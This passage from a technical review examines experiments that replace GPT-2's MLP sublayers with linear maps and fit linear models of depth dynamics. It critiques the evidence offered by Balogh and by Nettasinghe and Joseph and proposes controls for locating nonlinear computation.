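Balogh describes the first five replacements as free, but the comparison is with an original model that was not fine-tuned. Replacing a single middle MLP without fine-tuning raises perplexity by about 2 percent, so the 8.8 percent drop after the first replacement probably comes from the 50 training steps. The model with five linear MLPs is 10 percent worse than the model with two, despite 150 more training steps.

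In a longer experiment, Balogh replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 and fine-tuned the model on up to 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Before any fine-tuning, the four replacements raised perplexity by 17.9 percent. The increases from replacing middle layers one at a time would compound to about 10 percent at most, although Balogh measured those with a different set-up. The same untuned model was 36.7 percent worse on the fiction passages of LAMBADA, so maps fitted to Wikipedia degraded the model about twice as much on another kind of text.

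Balogh concludes from the later stages of this experiment that the four MLPs were harmful. The fine-tuning control reported earlier contradicts this. After fine-tuning, perplexity was about 1.5 percent higher with linear maps in place of the four MLPs than with the MLPs intact.

Only the gated version did better than the control, and it kept all four MLPs. Its gates could have turned the MLPs off but gave them an average weight of 36 percent. The gated version also added the linear maps and 262,000 gate parameters to the original network, so its lower perplexity could come from the extra flexibility.

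The small drop in performance after fine-tuning shows that GPT-2 Medium can learn to predict Wikipedia text with four linear MLPs. It is weak evidence of how much nonlinear computation those MLPs did before, because the other 20 MLPs and all the attention sublayers could have adapted to replace it.

Balogh infers from the performance lost in single replacements that nonlinear work is concentrated in the first and last layers, and proposes models with larger MLPs there and linear maps in the middle. A training experiment supports the opposite arrangement. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) removed the MLPs from some layers and widened the others to keep the parameter count constant, then trained each model from scratch. Models with 12 to 40 layers scored on average 1.3 to 3.8 percent better than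 the standard design when only the middle 70 percent of layers had MLPs.

In the largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, the middle placement gained 1.3 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for the first 70 percent of layers and 0.5 percent for the last 70 percent. The pattern was less clear in the smaller models, and with 12 layers the best design put MLPs in the last 90 percent. The experiment removed the linear part of each MLP along with the nonlinear part, and training could reorganize everything else. The results are therefore evidence against Balogh's proposed design, but they don't show where an ordinary trained model does its nonlinear computation.

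### Linear models of small changes across depth

Another group of studies treats depth as time and fits a linear model to the residual stream as it passes through the layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, asked how a small push to the last token's vector at one layer affects the final layer. They used ten classification datasets, covering topics such as toxicity and sentiment. For each layer, they took the difference between the average vectors of the two classes and scaled it to length 1, which gives a concept direction. The prediction has three steps:

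1. Run a prompt and compute each layer's Jacobian $A_\ell(p)$ at the last token's vector, holding all earlier positions fixed.
2. Project the Jacobians onto 32 directions, chosen to include the concept direction and to follow where the layers carry a push along it.
3. Multiply the small matrices to predict how much a push before layer $k$ changes the final vector along the concept direction.

The model behind these steps is

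$$\delta x_{\ell+1}\approx A_\ell(p)\,\delta x_\ell ,$$

where $\delta x_\ell$ is the change in the last token's vector at layer $\ell$ and $p$ is the prompt. Holding earlier positions fixed loses nothing here, because the last token cannot affect them.

In GPT-2 Large, the predicted and measured effects for the different layers had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 on every dataset shown. The predictions were also useful for steering the model. Spreading a push equally over all layers often took two to five times as much total energy, measured by the squared sizes of the pushes, as following the schedule derived from the linear model.

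This result is compatible with strongly nonlinear sublayers. Any smooth function is nearly linear for small enough changes around one input. A ReLU MLP is exactly linear until a change switches a neuron on or off, even if no single affine map fits it across many tokens. The method computes new matrices $A_\ell(p)$ for each prompt, and the nonlinearity appears in how they change between prompts. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe their model as "deliberately local" and say it is not a global law of transformer computation.

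The pushes in the main experiments were also very small, with a length of 0.1. Balogh measured an average length of about 42 for the output vectors of the last MLP in GPT-2 Large. One test used pushes of length 0.5, which is still only about 1 percent of that average.

The measurement also cancels some nonlinear effects. Nettasinghe and Joseph push in both directions and take half the difference between the responses, which removes all even nonlinearity. A GELU neuron with pre-activation zero has only even nonlinearity, so it would look exactly linear for a push of any size. Measuring the response in each direction separately and comparing the two, with pushes as large as a sublayer's usual output, would be a much stronger test of linearity.

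The average rank correlation with the full model rose with size, from 0.77 in GPT-2 Small to 0.81 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.995 in GPT-2 Large. Nettasinghe and Joseph call this a scaling principle, but it rests on three models from one family, and most of the improvement occurs between the second and the third. Rank correlation also ignores errors in overall scale. A helpful baseline would keep only the skip connections, which carry a push forward unchanged. The predicted effect at each layer would be the dot product of that layer's concept direction with the final layer's. If this baseline did almost as well in GPT-2 Large, the high correlation there would be little evidence about what the sublayers compute.

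Other studies fit linear models to larger differences. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits one linear operator per topic to the steps between layers. It justifies this partly by citing the near-perfect linear relation between adjacent layers that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported. That relation is due in large part to the skip connection.

A linear model can describe a nonlinear system exactly if it tracks suitable functions of the state. For example, the rule $x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell^2$ is nonlinear, but for positive values the logarithm doubles at each step. *Intrinsic Structure* adds the logarithm of the stream's length to its linear model for a similar reason. With this addition, the model's largest growth factor for GPT-2 small was 1.137 per layer, close to the measured growth of 1.111. The fit is a useful description of how the stream grows, but it does not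 show that the layers are linear, because taking the logarithm is itself a nonlinear step.

### Evidence that would support a claim about location

To claim that one sublayer does more nonlinear computation than another, an investigator needs to state the input distribution, including the length of the text windows and the treatment of first tokens. The investigator also needs to count layer normalization as either inside every sublayer or outside every one. The report can then give linear recoverability, the drop in model performance when the linear fit replaces the sublayer, and the size of the remainder relative to the residual stream.

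The substitution is already an intervention, but it needs controls. One is the replacement with an average output described earlier. Another keeps the MLP intact and adds the nonlinear remainder from a randomly chosen other token. This disturbs the residual stream about as much as the substitution does, and in similar directions, but is unrelated to the current token. If the substitution harms performance clearly more than this control does, the model probably uses the way the remainder depends on the input. If the harm is similar, later layers may simply be sensitive to errors of that kind.

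These tests support claims about the trained model only if the rest of the network stays frozen. Fine-tuning the rest tests whether other sublayers can learn to do the same work. Replacing two sublayers separately and then together would show whether they compensate for each other. Attention sublayers also need to be replaced with linear surrogates, for instance by holding their attention patterns constant. Results from the MLPs alone can be used to rank the MLPs against one another, but they cannot show how nonlinear computation is divided between MLPs and attention.
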